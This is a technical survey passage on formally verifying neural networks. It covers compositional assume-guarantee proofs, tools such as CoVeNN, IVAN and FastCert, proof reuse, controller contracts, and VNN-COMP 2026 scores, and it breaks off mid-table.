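Suppose two units both compute z², but errors in one affect the output ten times as much as errors in the other. With three pieces each, the error limit is 10/9 + 1/9, or about 1.22. Giving four pieces to the more important unit and two to the other reduces it to 10/16 + 1/4, or about 0.88. Dividing pieces among the units of a whole network is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but manageable here because the total number of pieces is a fairly small whole number.

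Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on KANs with 20 to about 22,000 parameters, using mixed-integer programming to bound the outputs. With an average of five pieces per unit and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, their allocation gave a narrower output range than an equal allocation on 10 of 13 networks, the same range on one and a wider range on two. On the largest of these networks, which predicts the weather, it reduced the width from 0.877 to 0.691. On a network with 53,200 parameters, the solver ran out of time with both allocations in nearly all settings.

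The output ranges that Schwartz and colleagues report are not strictly proved. Their program finds the error of a straight piece by comparing it with the curve at 1,000 points, but the curve could be further away between these points. The paper describes a correction for this, which they left out of the program because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand.

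## How are summaries of modules combined into a verdict on the whole network?

In the example network, the condition a + b ≤ 2 connects a proof about the first layer with a proof about the second. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the general form of this argument. Write ⟨A, N, G⟩ for the claim that every input of module N that meets condition A gives an output that meets condition G. For a module N1 followed by a module N2, the rule is:

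If ⟨A, N1, I⟩ and ⟨I, N2, G⟩ hold, then ⟨A, N1 then N2, G⟩ holds.

To prove it, take any input x that meets A. The first claim implies that N1(x) meets I, so the second implies that N2(N1(x)), the output of the whole network, meets G. In a longer chain, the same step leads from each interface to the next.

With this rule, a verifier can check each module separately instead of examining every combination of the modules' patterns. But the proof for the second module must cover every value that meets I, including values the first module never produces.

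If a property is true, a suitable condition I always exists, because the exact set of reachable interface values is one. The hard part is finding a condition simple enough to use, but it often doesn't have to be exact. For the property "y is at most 5", the looser condition a + b ≤ 2.3 also works, since 3a + b then stays below the limit of 7 found earlier. If the condition is too loose, the second check fails even though the property may be true, so a failed check does not disprove the property.

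### A short proof for a network of any depth

The tent map, g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), is the best case for this rule. A network of k copies has 2ᵏ linear pieces, but a proof that its output stays between 0 and 1 needs only two checks:

- For x from 0 to 1/2, g(x) = 2x, which runs from 0 to 1.
- For x from 1/2 to 1, g(x) = 2 − 2x, which runs from 1 back to 0.

So g maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. If the condition at every interface is "between 0 and 1", the rule gives the same limits for the final output whether k is 10 or 10,000. The modules are identical, so one proof covers them all. In a trained network, each module has its own weights and needs its own proof, and somebody has to find a condition for each interface.

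The same summary cannot prove that g(g(x)) is at most 0.4 when x is between 0 and 0.1, even though this bound holds because both copies double such small inputs. The summary does not connect particular inputs with particular outputs, so it allows any result up to 1. A chain with narrower conditions proves the bound, since the first copy maps [0, 0.1] to [0, 0.2] and the second maps that to [0, 0.4].

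Narrower intervals do not help with every question. After ten copies, the inputs that give an output above 1/2 form 512 separate intervals, and a property that depends on which one contains the input needs a far more detailed summary.

### How looseness builds up

The short proof also depends on checking the two regions of g exactly. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs in g as independent and gives a range of −2 to 2 for the first copy. With that range as input, the second copy gives −6 to 4, and the third gives −14 to 8. After ten copies, the computed range is −2,046 to 1,024, while the true range is still 0 to 1. The computed range widens because each copy adds its own error and magnifies the error from earlier copies.

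Exact checks inside each module do not always prevent this, because the form of the interface condition can also lose information. Suppose one module computes s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2, and the next recovers x1 as (s + t)/2 and x2 as (s − t)/2. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the exact range of both s and t is −2 to 2. But a box bounds s and t separately, so it allows both to be 2, and the computed range of the recovered x1 is −2 to 2. Ten such pairs of modules make the range 1,024 times as wide, although together they leave the inputs unchanged.

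Two extra relations that keep s + t and s − t between −2 and 2 would prevent the growth. A chain of summaries therefore needs either relations between the interface values or few interfaces.

### Finding interface conditions automatically

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, introduce a tool called CoVeNN that uses few interfaces and puts a box at each one. It relies on an existing verifier, such as NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN, for every individual proof:

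1. Cut the network into consecutive modules.
2. Have the verifier compute coarse bounds on the first module's outputs. Use them as the input box for the second module, and continue to the end. If the final bounds prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, return to the first module and search for its lowest and highest outputs by following gradients. These sampled bounds are usually too narrow to be true for all inputs.
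4. Choose limits between the sampled and coarse bounds, and ask the verifier to prove them for the neurons with the widest ranges.
5. If the verifier cannot prove a limit, loosen it to the value that the verifier did prove.
6. Do the same for each later module except the last, then check the last module with the new box. Repeat for up to four rounds.

The procedure can prove that y is at most 5 in the example network. If the network is cut just before the second layer's ReLUs, the interface consists of p and q, the pre-activations of c and d. Linear bounds give p ≤ 2 and q ≤ 2. Since y = 2 ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), these bounds only prove that y is at most 6.

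A gradient search finds inputs with p = 1. The candidate limit, p ≤ 4/3, is a third of the way from that value to the coarse bound. The verifier can prove this limit by splitting into three cases: b inactive; b active and a inactive; and both active. In each, p is at most 1. The second module then gives y ≤ 2 × 4/3 + 2, or about 4.67, which completes the proof.

The result is sound even if the search is poor. Suppose the highest value the search found were p = 0.4. The candidate limit would be about 0.93, which p can exceed, so the verifier would prove p ≤ 1 instead, and CoVeNN would use that limit.

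The verifier uses the sampled bounds as a target, and branch and bound can stop as soon as it reaches them. Duong and colleagues note that the method works for any activation function, not only ReLU, because the conditions are plain ranges.

### What CoVeNN proved

The tests covered seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory and with a limit of one hour per property. Four networks were ResNets, image classifiers with skip connections. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Their properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original image under small pixel changes. The table gives the number of properties proved, with NeuralSAT as CoVeNN's underlying verifier:

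| Network | Layers | Neurons | Modules | CoVeNN | CoVeNN, coarse bounds only | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
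| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The breakdown comes from the manuscript that Duong and colleagues submitted for review, and their conference slides repeat the totals for CoVeNN and NeuralSAT.

Most of CoVeNN's advantage comes from needing less GPU memory at once. The benchmarks were meant to exceed what existing verifiers can handle, and the standalone tools failed on the larger networks mainly because they ran out of GPU memory. On the six-block ResNet, which fits in memory, CoVeNN did not split the network and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. A GPU with more memory would probably narrow the gap. Moving the work to ordinary memory did not help on the problems that had exhausted the GPU, because either the operating system stopped the verifiers or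 a single pass of computing bounds took more than 30 minutes.

The tighter limits helped most on the VAEs and the 18-block ResNet. On that ResNet, CoVeNN tightened the limits on only about 6 percent of the neurons, by about 5 percent of their range on average, and the number of proofs rose from 9 to 18. On the 12-block and 36-block ResNets, tightening gave no additional proofs.

CoVeNN proved the most properties when it tightened 128 neurons in each round. With 64, it proved only 83 because the boxes stayed too loose, and with 256, it proved only 91 or 92 because the extra checks used up the time. When CoVeNN used α,β-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, the total fell to 59, which Duong and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker support for a type of layer that the VAEs use.

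CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown". It proves nothing false if the underlying verifier is sound, but it is not complete, since even the tightest box may be too weak to prove a true property. Forty-two of the 140 properties were not settled by any tool, so each of those may be true or false.

### Where to cut

CoVeNN preferably cuts a network at the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers support the resulting modules. Where possible, it also cuts late in the network and at points that few values cross, and it makes modules as large as the verifier can handle to keep the number of interfaces small.

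The example network shows how much the position of the cut can matter. The tightest box on a and b, right after the first layer's ReLUs, gives only the bound of 6 found earlier. If the cut comes one step later, at p and q, the tightest box has p ≤ 1 and q ≤ 2, and the bound is exactly 4. Both interfaces carry two numbers, but the later one works better because the first module has already combined a and b, so the box doesn't need to capture how they are related.

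Zhong and colleagues also end their blocks just before a ReLU. Ending them after the ReLU made back-substitution take more computation without improving accuracy.

Skip connections make a cut wider, because the interface must include every value that a later module uses. Suppose a skip connection in the example subtracts x1 from the output. The interface at p and q must then carry x1 as well. The true maximum of y − x1 is 3, at (1, 1). A box on the three values does not record how x1 relates to p and q, so it allows p = 1, q = 2 and x1 = −1 together, which gives 5.

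The natural places to cut a ResNet are between its residual blocks, because an interface inside a block has to carry the values on both the main path and the skip connection, often twice as many as between blocks. An autoencoder has an even better place to cut, at the short code between the half that compresses the image and the half that reconstructs it.

Hardware limits can also determine where a network is split. An Ising machine searches for low-energy arrangements of two-state elements called spins, and the number of spins limits the problems it can handle. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a network into two parts. An ordinary computer uses interval or linear bounds to compute a range for each output of the first part, and the Ising machine searches only the second part.

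One of Li and colleagues' test networks, a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, needs one binary choice per ReLU, or 96 in all. Cutting the network after the first layer would leave 32. Li and colleagues point out that the result is still sound but no longer complete, because the box may contain values that the first part cannot produce. Their main experiments do not test the split, so its effect on the number of proofs is unknown.

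### Do trained networks have separate parts?

A network can always be cut between layers, because running the pieces in sequence still computes exactly the original function. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, study a more demanding split, which divides a classifier into smaller networks that run in parallel, one for each class.

They keep the trained weights and learn which neurons each class needs, dropping half of them. The combined classifier picks the class whose network gives the highest score. It passes their test if it meets three conditions:

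- It disagrees with the original on at most 10 percent of the inputs near a decision boundary, taken as the fifth of the data where the top two scores are closest.
- The neurons that two parts share make up at most half of all the neurons that either part uses.
- Each part omits at least 30 percent of the network.

| Model | Task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
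| BERT (language) | DBPedia, 14 classes | 5.2% | 36% | yes |
| BERT (language) | AG News, 4 classes | 21.3% | 40% | no |
| ResNet (images) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | above the limit | within the limit | no |
| DeiT (images) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | above the limit | within the limit | no |

The conditions on agreement and overlap conflict. When Lee and colleagues removed individual weights from BERT instead of whole neurons, disagreement on DBPedia fell to about 1 percent, but the 14 parts overlapped by 99.4 percent, so they were almost identical. In the image models, every setting that improved agreement also increased the overlap.

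Lee and colleagues conclude that language models store information about each class in more separate places than image models do. The evidence is weak because only one of the two language tasks passed, and the tasks differ in subject matter and vocabulary as well as the number of classes. Even on DBPedia, the part for one class disagreed with the original on 51 percent of boundary inputs, and the comparison between classes made up for most of these errors.

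These failures suggest that image classifiers lack the independent components that make large programs easier to analyse. The failures do not count against CoVeNN, which proved properties of ResNets without needing a separate part for each class. Even after a successful split, a property proved for the parts might fail for the original network, because Lee and colleagues measure agreement only on samples. They leave the verification of separate parts to future work.

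### Working backwards from a failure

Finding a failure requires a different chain. A proof needs every interface value to be safe, while a failure needs one bad value that the earlier modules can produce. A search can start at the output:

1. Find an interface value for which the last module violates the property.
2. Check whether the module before it can produce that value, and from which input.
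3. If it can, continue backwards until the search reaches an allowed input of the network. Run the whole network on this input to confirm the failure.
4. If it cannot, record a condition that excludes the value, preferably along with many similar ones, and search again.

To check the property "y is at most 3.5", the search starts with the box in which a and b each range from 0 to 2. The worst pair is (2, 2), where y = 6. Producing it would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 = 2, which is outside the square. Since a + b never exceeds 2 on the square, the search can add this as a condition, which excludes a corner of the box. The worst remaining pair is (2, 0), where y = 4. The input (1, 1) produces this pair, and a forward pass confirms that the property fails.

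The same loop can also end in a proof. For the property "y is at most 5", the pair (2, 2) again appears to be a violation. Once the condition a + b ≤ 2 excludes that pair, none of the remaining pairs violates the property, so it is proved.

Step 2 is the difficult step because few of the possible interface values in a wide layer are reachable. Checking whether the earlier module can reach any value in a set of bad values is more useful than testing individual values, but such a set can consist of many polyhedra.

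Ordinary gradient attacks avoid this difficulty because they change the network's input, so they only produce reachable values. A backward pass through the whole network also takes time roughly proportional to its depth. Splitting a network into modules therefore matters less for finding failures than for proofs, though it could still help where gradients are zero or lead to the wrong corner.

Several parts of this loop already exist. SMASH combines both kinds of summary for ordinary programs, and PREMAP2 approximates the inputs that lead to a given output condition. CoVeNN tightens its conditions without using failures. Duong and colleagues plan to use counterexamples to identify which interface limits to tighten, but they have not built this. Li and colleagues' split would need a similar check, because a violation found in the second part may start from a value that the first part never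 produces.

### Networks inside larger systems

Often the module of interest is a whole network, and the rest of the system is ordinary software and physical objects. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof in two. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets a condition, called its contract. People then write a proof that the system is safe with any controller that meets the contract, and a program called a theorem prover checks it.

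Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car's sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings, r1 and r0, and outputs a change in velocity, u. Its contract is:

If r0 and r1 are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then u differs from r0 − 2r1 by less than 1.25.

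To see why this is enough, let the car's last two true positions be p0 and p1. With no change in wind or velocity, it would move as far as in the last step and reach 2p1 − p0. The ideal correction r0 − 2r1 cancels this completely, apart from the sensor errors. The next position is therefore less than

0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3

units from the centre, where the terms are the error in r0, twice the error in r1, the network's permitted deviation and the change in the wind. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the contract applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, it never gets 3 units away from the centre, however long it drives.

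The limit of 3.25 has the same role as the interval from 0 to 1 in the tent map proof. One check of a network with two inputs covers a drive of any length. Tools that compute the reachable states of the network and the car together are more automatic, but Daggitt and colleagues note that they usually cover only a limited period and slow down quickly as the period gets longer.

In their language, Vehicle, the engineer writes the contract once. Vehicle can then generate a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement of the contract for a theorem prover. Earlier work by Teuber and colleagues also split a proof this way, but joined the two halves by hand. Daggitt and colleagues completed the car proof in four theorem provers. In one of them, Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller and continuous dynamics stays safe for unlimited time.

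A general theory defines when one contract can replace another. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes a contract as an assumption and a guarantee. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. For the car, a controller that works for readings up to 4 and deviates by less than 1 refines the required contract, so the safety proof still holds. The combined contract of several components guarantees everything that their individual contracts do.

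Perception is harder to include. The car proof assumes that the sensor error is at most 0.25. If a camera and a second network estimated the position, this bound would have to be proved for every image the camera might take on the road. Nobody has a mathematical description of that set of images. A proof for small pixel changes around some recorded images would cover only a tiny part of it.

Vin, Miller and colleagues address such cases in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework that accepts components ranging from readable code to black boxes. Engineers can prove the contracts of some components and test others statistically. A statistical test establishes, at some confidence level, that a contract holds with at least a certain probability. When two independent tests support a combined contract, their confidence levels multiply, so two tests at 95 percent give about 90 percent. With ten such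 tests, the combined confidence falls to about 60 percent. To keep it at 95 percent, each test would need about 99.5 percent.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda for extending contracts to systems built around large general-purpose models. Engineers would verify each component locally, then check that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next, including where a network's output becomes a symbolic description for other software. Nobody has yet built this complete chain.

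## When can a summary or a proof be used again?

Developers usually verify more than one property or more than one version of a network. They may check hundreds of possible changes to one image, narrow a property until it holds, or compress the network and then have to prove the property again. A verifier that starts from scratch each time repeats much of its work.

A verifier can reuse a conclusion from an earlier proof, such as "every pair (a, b) in this box gives y ≤ 5", once it has checked that the conclusion covers the new case. Or it can reuse only the way it split the problem, and prove each part again. Reusing the split is always sound, because the parts cover the whole problem whatever the property or the weights, but the verifier still has to compute a bound for every part.

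### Different inputs, same network

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, introduced proof sharing, which stores a verified set of values at a middle layer. They call this set a template:

1. Verify one input set, and record a box around the values it produces at the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge the box while the verifier can still prove the property for everything in it, using only the remaining layers. If even the original box is too loose for a proof, shrink it.
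3. For a new input set, compute the values at the same layer. If they all lie in the box, the property holds and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

In assume-guarantee terms, the template is an interface condition whose second half already has a proof.

A verifier checks the property "y is at most 5" in the example network, starting with all inputs within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.6) in each coordinate. For these inputs, a lies between 0.6 and 1, and b is 0. The verifier can enlarge this box of values until a ranges from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 1, because the second layer still gives a y of at most 5 there. This larger box is the template. Inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.4) give a between 1 and 1.4 and b between 0.2 and 0.6. These values lie inside the template, so the inputs need no further analysis, even though they do not overlap with the first input set.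 Inputs within 0.1 of (0.9, −0.7) give b above 1, which is outside the template, so the verifier analyses the second layer for them and finds that y is at most 2.4.

Fischer and colleagues applied this to patch attacks, which can set every pixel in a 2 × 2 square to any value. A 28 × 28 image has 729 positions for the square, and each needs its own proof. They built the template from a different kind of change, in which every pixel may vary slightly. Few patches fall inside the template at the input, but many do deeper in the network. In a preliminary test on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, about 63 percent of the patches fell inside it after one layer and 87 percent after five. They suggest this happens because the computed sets become looser with depth and because a network gives similar images increasingly similar internal values.

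On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, 94.1 percent of the patches matched a template, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. The speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 2 times on four networks, and from 1.6 to 2.9 times for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness. Using more templates, one for each quarter of the image, raised the share of matches to 95.0 percent but increased the average time to 3.49 seconds, longer than with no templates.

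Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a network has L layers that each take the same time, the template sits after layer k, and a fraction ρ of the queries match it. If making and checking templates takes a fraction o of the ordinary verification time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 + o − ρ(L − k)/L).

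In a seven-layer network with o = 0.15, a template after the second layer makes verification about twice as fast if 90 percent of queries match. If fewer than 21 percent match, it makes verification slower. A template after the sixth layer makes verification slower even if every query matches, because it saves at most a seventh of the work, which is less than o.

### Why queries miss the template

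Das and colleagues measured match rates on 12 networks, all with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used one network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and four trained with methods that aim at provable robustness. They took 100 images per network and generated 1,000 queries per image. Each query allowed arbitrary changes to between 1 and 30 random pixels. They also tested patches and, on MNIST, rotations, with similar results.

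They attribute the differences mainly to unstable neurons. If a query lies inside a template, every neuron that is unstable in the query must also be unstable in the template. Suppose ten queries each have ten unstable neurons. If all the queries have the same ten, a template containing them needs only ten unstable neurons, but if no two queries share any, it needs 100. Each unstable neuron adds approximation error in the remaining layers, so a template with 100 is much less likely to allow a proof.

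To measure this, Das and colleagues count jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a chosen share of the queries. In most networks, the count for the first layer drops quickly as that share rises, and few queries match there. In later layers, queries share more stable neurons and match more often. Networks trained for provable robustness usually have higher match rates, but the rates vary with the training method. At the second layer on MNIST, the rate was about 80 percent for one such method and below 60 percent for another.

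A match also requires the ranges of the neurons' values to fit inside the template, and those ranges can differ even when the same neurons are stable. On CIFAR-10, early layers of the networks with ordinary and adversarial training had many jointly stable neurons but few matches.

Their tool, FastCert, decides whether to use templates before verification starts. For each image, it runs 200 sample queries with one, two or four templates at each candidate layer. It keeps only the layers where the estimated match rate is above the break-even point, and if there are none, it verifies without templates. Das and colleagues compared it with the earlier rule of placing one template at each of layers 2 and 3, on 750,000 queries per network from verifiers of three-pixel attacks. These verifiers check larger sets of pixels at once, since a proof for 100 pixels covers every group of three among them.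 The table shows some of the results with zonotope bounds:

| Network | Matches, fixed layers | Matches, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed layers | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training (large) | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training (large) | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
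| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

FastCert was faster than the fixed rule in 46 of 48 comparisons, by a factor of 1.13 on average. Much of its advantage comes from avoiding slowdowns. Where templates were useless, the fixed rule slowed verification by about 10 percent on average and FastCert by 1.6 percent.

Convolutional networks gained at most 8 percent. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the image, so information spreads slowly and matches occur late. The tests also used only quick bounds without splitting, and each template covered a single image. Fischer and colleagues describe how to build templates that cover several images by clustering the sets computed from training data.

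### Related questions about one network

A verifier that splits on neurons learns conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep these conflicts for later runs. A conflict remains valid under three conditions:

- The network is the same.
- The new input set lies inside the old one.
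- Every output that violates the new property also violates the old one.

Suppose a verifier checks whether y is at most 3.5 on the whole square. It finds that y cannot exceed 2 if a is inactive or if c is inactive. It records both conflicts, then finds the counterexample (1, 1) and stops. If the user now asks the same question for inputs with x1 at most 0.8, both conflicts still hold, so the verifier only has to consider inputs for which a and c are both active. The property is true on this smaller set, where y reaches at most 3.4.

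The conflicts would be wrong for the property "y is at most 1.5". At (1, −1), a is inactive and y is 2, which violates this property but not the old one. A verifier that reused the conflict about a would miss this violation.

If the old run had proved its property, the stricter question would not need a new run. Reusing conflicts is therefore useful mainly after a run that found a counterexample or timed out. Both happen often when a verifier searches for the largest ε at which an image is robust. After a failure at one ε, the verifier tries a smaller box inside the old one and can keep the conflicts.

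Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and ran the search on 1,000 digit images. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of completed searches rose from 160 to 185. They also tested input splitting, where each half of an unfinished problem inherits the conflicts found so far. On 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In the search for ε, the verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts ruled out a branch or fixed a neuron's state only about eight times.

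The third test was to find the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a traffic-sign classification. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those images, reuse reduced the average set size within the time limit only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up a similar task by storing the final subproblems of one search and starting the next search from them. The queries do not have to be related in any particular way, because the verifier proves every subproblem again. The list of feasible paths from exhaustive exploration can also be reused to check any postcondition on the same inputs.

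### New versions of a network

Developers often change a network after training. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, pruning removes connections or neurons, and fine-tuning trains the network further. Any such change can make an old bound false, so a verifier cannot reuse its earlier conclusions without rechecking them. But the splits that worked on the original network will often work on the changed one.

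*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses these splits. Suppose the old proof that y is at most 5 first split the example network on a and then, with a active, on b. That search computed five bounds: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second. IVAN can start the new proof from the three final subproblems. It can also remove the split on a, which did not improve the bound of 5.5 in the active half. That leaves two subproblems, b inactive and b active.

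If the output changes from 2c + d to 2.1c + d, the bounds for these two become 4.1 and 4.8, and two calculations complete the new proof. If it changes to 2.5c + d, the second bound rises to 5.5. The property is still true because the maximum is 4.5, but the verifier has to split again.

Ugare and colleagues prove how much the last layer's weights can change before the old splits may stop working. The limit is the margin of the old proof divided by the largest possible length of the vector of values entering that layer. In the example, the smallest margin is 5 − 4.67 = 0.33. The computed ranges show that c and d are each at most 2, so the vector (c, d) has length at most 2.83. The old splits are therefore guaranteed to work for any change of up to about 0.12, including the change from 2 to 2.1.

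Their experiments changed weights throughout the network. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over the same verifier without reuse, for robustness properties. In the last three columns, every weight changed randomly by up to the stated percentage:

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
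| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

When the weights changed by 5 percent, reuse lost most of its benefit, and at 10 percent it slowed verification on four of the five networks. The old splits no longer suited the new weights, but IVAN still had to work through them. Ugare and colleagues note that even the 2 percent change alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does.

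Reuse helped most on hard problems. In one proof, IVAN reduced the search tree from 345 nodes to 28 and had to compute bounds for only the 14 leaf nodes, which cut the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Easy problems took slightly longer. On ACAS Xu networks, with input splitting, the speed-up was 9.5 times for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times for 8-bit weights.

If compression has broken the property, the verifier should search first where a counterexample is most likely. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that ranks the old subproblems by their bounds and their depth in the search tree. On 1,445 problems, Olive outperformed IVAN mainly where counterexamples existed and matched it where the property held.

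*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses conflicts instead of splits. It first reduces each conflict to a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of neuron states from which nothing can be removed without losing the contradiction. For example, if "neuron a inactive and neuron b active" rules out a counterexample but "neuron a inactive" is enough on its own, the method keeps only the shorter condition. It then checks each core on the compressed network. A core that still holds rules out every combination of neuron states containing it, and if a core fails, the method starts a new search from that core's neuron states.

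Most cores remained valid after quantisation. On the ACAS Xu problems, at least 90 percent did in every case, and all did in 17.4 percent of cases. Pruning invalidated more cores. After Li and Li removed 20 percent of the connections from small digit classifiers, more than 80 percent of the cores remained valid in 47.2 percent of cases, but fewer than 20 percent did in 16.7 percent of cases.

The average speed-up was 14.1 times after quantisation and 9.2 times after pruning, though in three pruning cases reuse was much slower than starting again. These figures are larger than IVAN's, but Li and Li compared against their own basic solver, which they chose to isolate the effect of the cores. They acknowledge that the solver's overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The digit classifiers also had at most 200 neurons, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a fast verifier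 on larger networks.

### Modules that repeat

A verifier can reuse work within a single proof when the same module runs repeatedly. For example, a recurrent network processes a sequence, such as sensor readings, one item at a time. It applies the same weights at every step and carries some values, its memory, to the next. A verifier can unroll it into an ordinary network with one copy per step, but the unrolled network grows with the length of the sequence, and the proof covers only sequences of that length.

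An inductive invariant avoids unrolling. It is a condition on the memory that meets three requirements:

- It holds at the start.
- If it holds before a step, it holds after the step for every allowed input.
- It implies the property.

For example, let the memory h start at 0 and change at each step to ReLU(h/2 + x), where x lies between −1 and 1. The condition "h is between 0 and 2" holds at the start. If it holds before a step, the new value is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so it holds afterwards. Checking this one ReLU step therefore proves the condition for sequences of any length, just as one interval covered every copy of the tent map.

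*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) automates this method. The program generates a candidate condition from preset forms and uses an ordinary verifier to check that it is an invariant. It then uses the invariant to build a feed-forward network that over-approximates the recurrent one, and verifies the property on the feed-forward network. The paper reports that this scales far better than unrolling, but finding a useful invariant automatically is known to be very difficult.

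A condition can be true at every step and still fail the second requirement. Suppose the memory is a point in the plane that starts within distance 1 of the origin, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. Both coordinates always stay between −1 and 1. But that condition also allows the point (1, 1), which rotates to (0, 1.41), so the check fails. The stronger condition "the distance from the origin is at most 1" passes the check and implies the original one, but a verifier that considers only boxes would never find it.

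A convolutional layer also repeats its weights, applying one small filter at every position of an image. A summary of the filter that covers all pixel values from 0 to 1 is therefore valid at every position. No induction is needed, because the copies run in parallel. However, neighbouring positions share pixels, and applying the summary separately at each position ignores this overlap.

Reuse has succeeded most clearly so far with controllers that run in a loop. The proof for the car in a crosswind uses induction to cover unlimited time. Lyapunov functions, such as those that Hyperlyve checks, also cover unlimited time, and they show progress toward a goal too.

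The docking queries that Elsaleh and colleagues used came from training a function meant to show that a spacecraft with a neural controller reaches its target while avoiding unsafe states. Conflicts can be reused across the pieces of one query, but not across versions of the function, because each counterexample led to retraining, which changes the function's weights.

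## How far do verifiers get today, and how are their verdicts checked?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues compared seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

### Rules and results in 2026

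The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU. Tools gained 10 points for a correct verdict, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". On each benchmark, the organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool got 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total. A tool with negative points on a benchmark got zero for it.

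| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (52.7%) | 1 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 (40.9%) | 58 |

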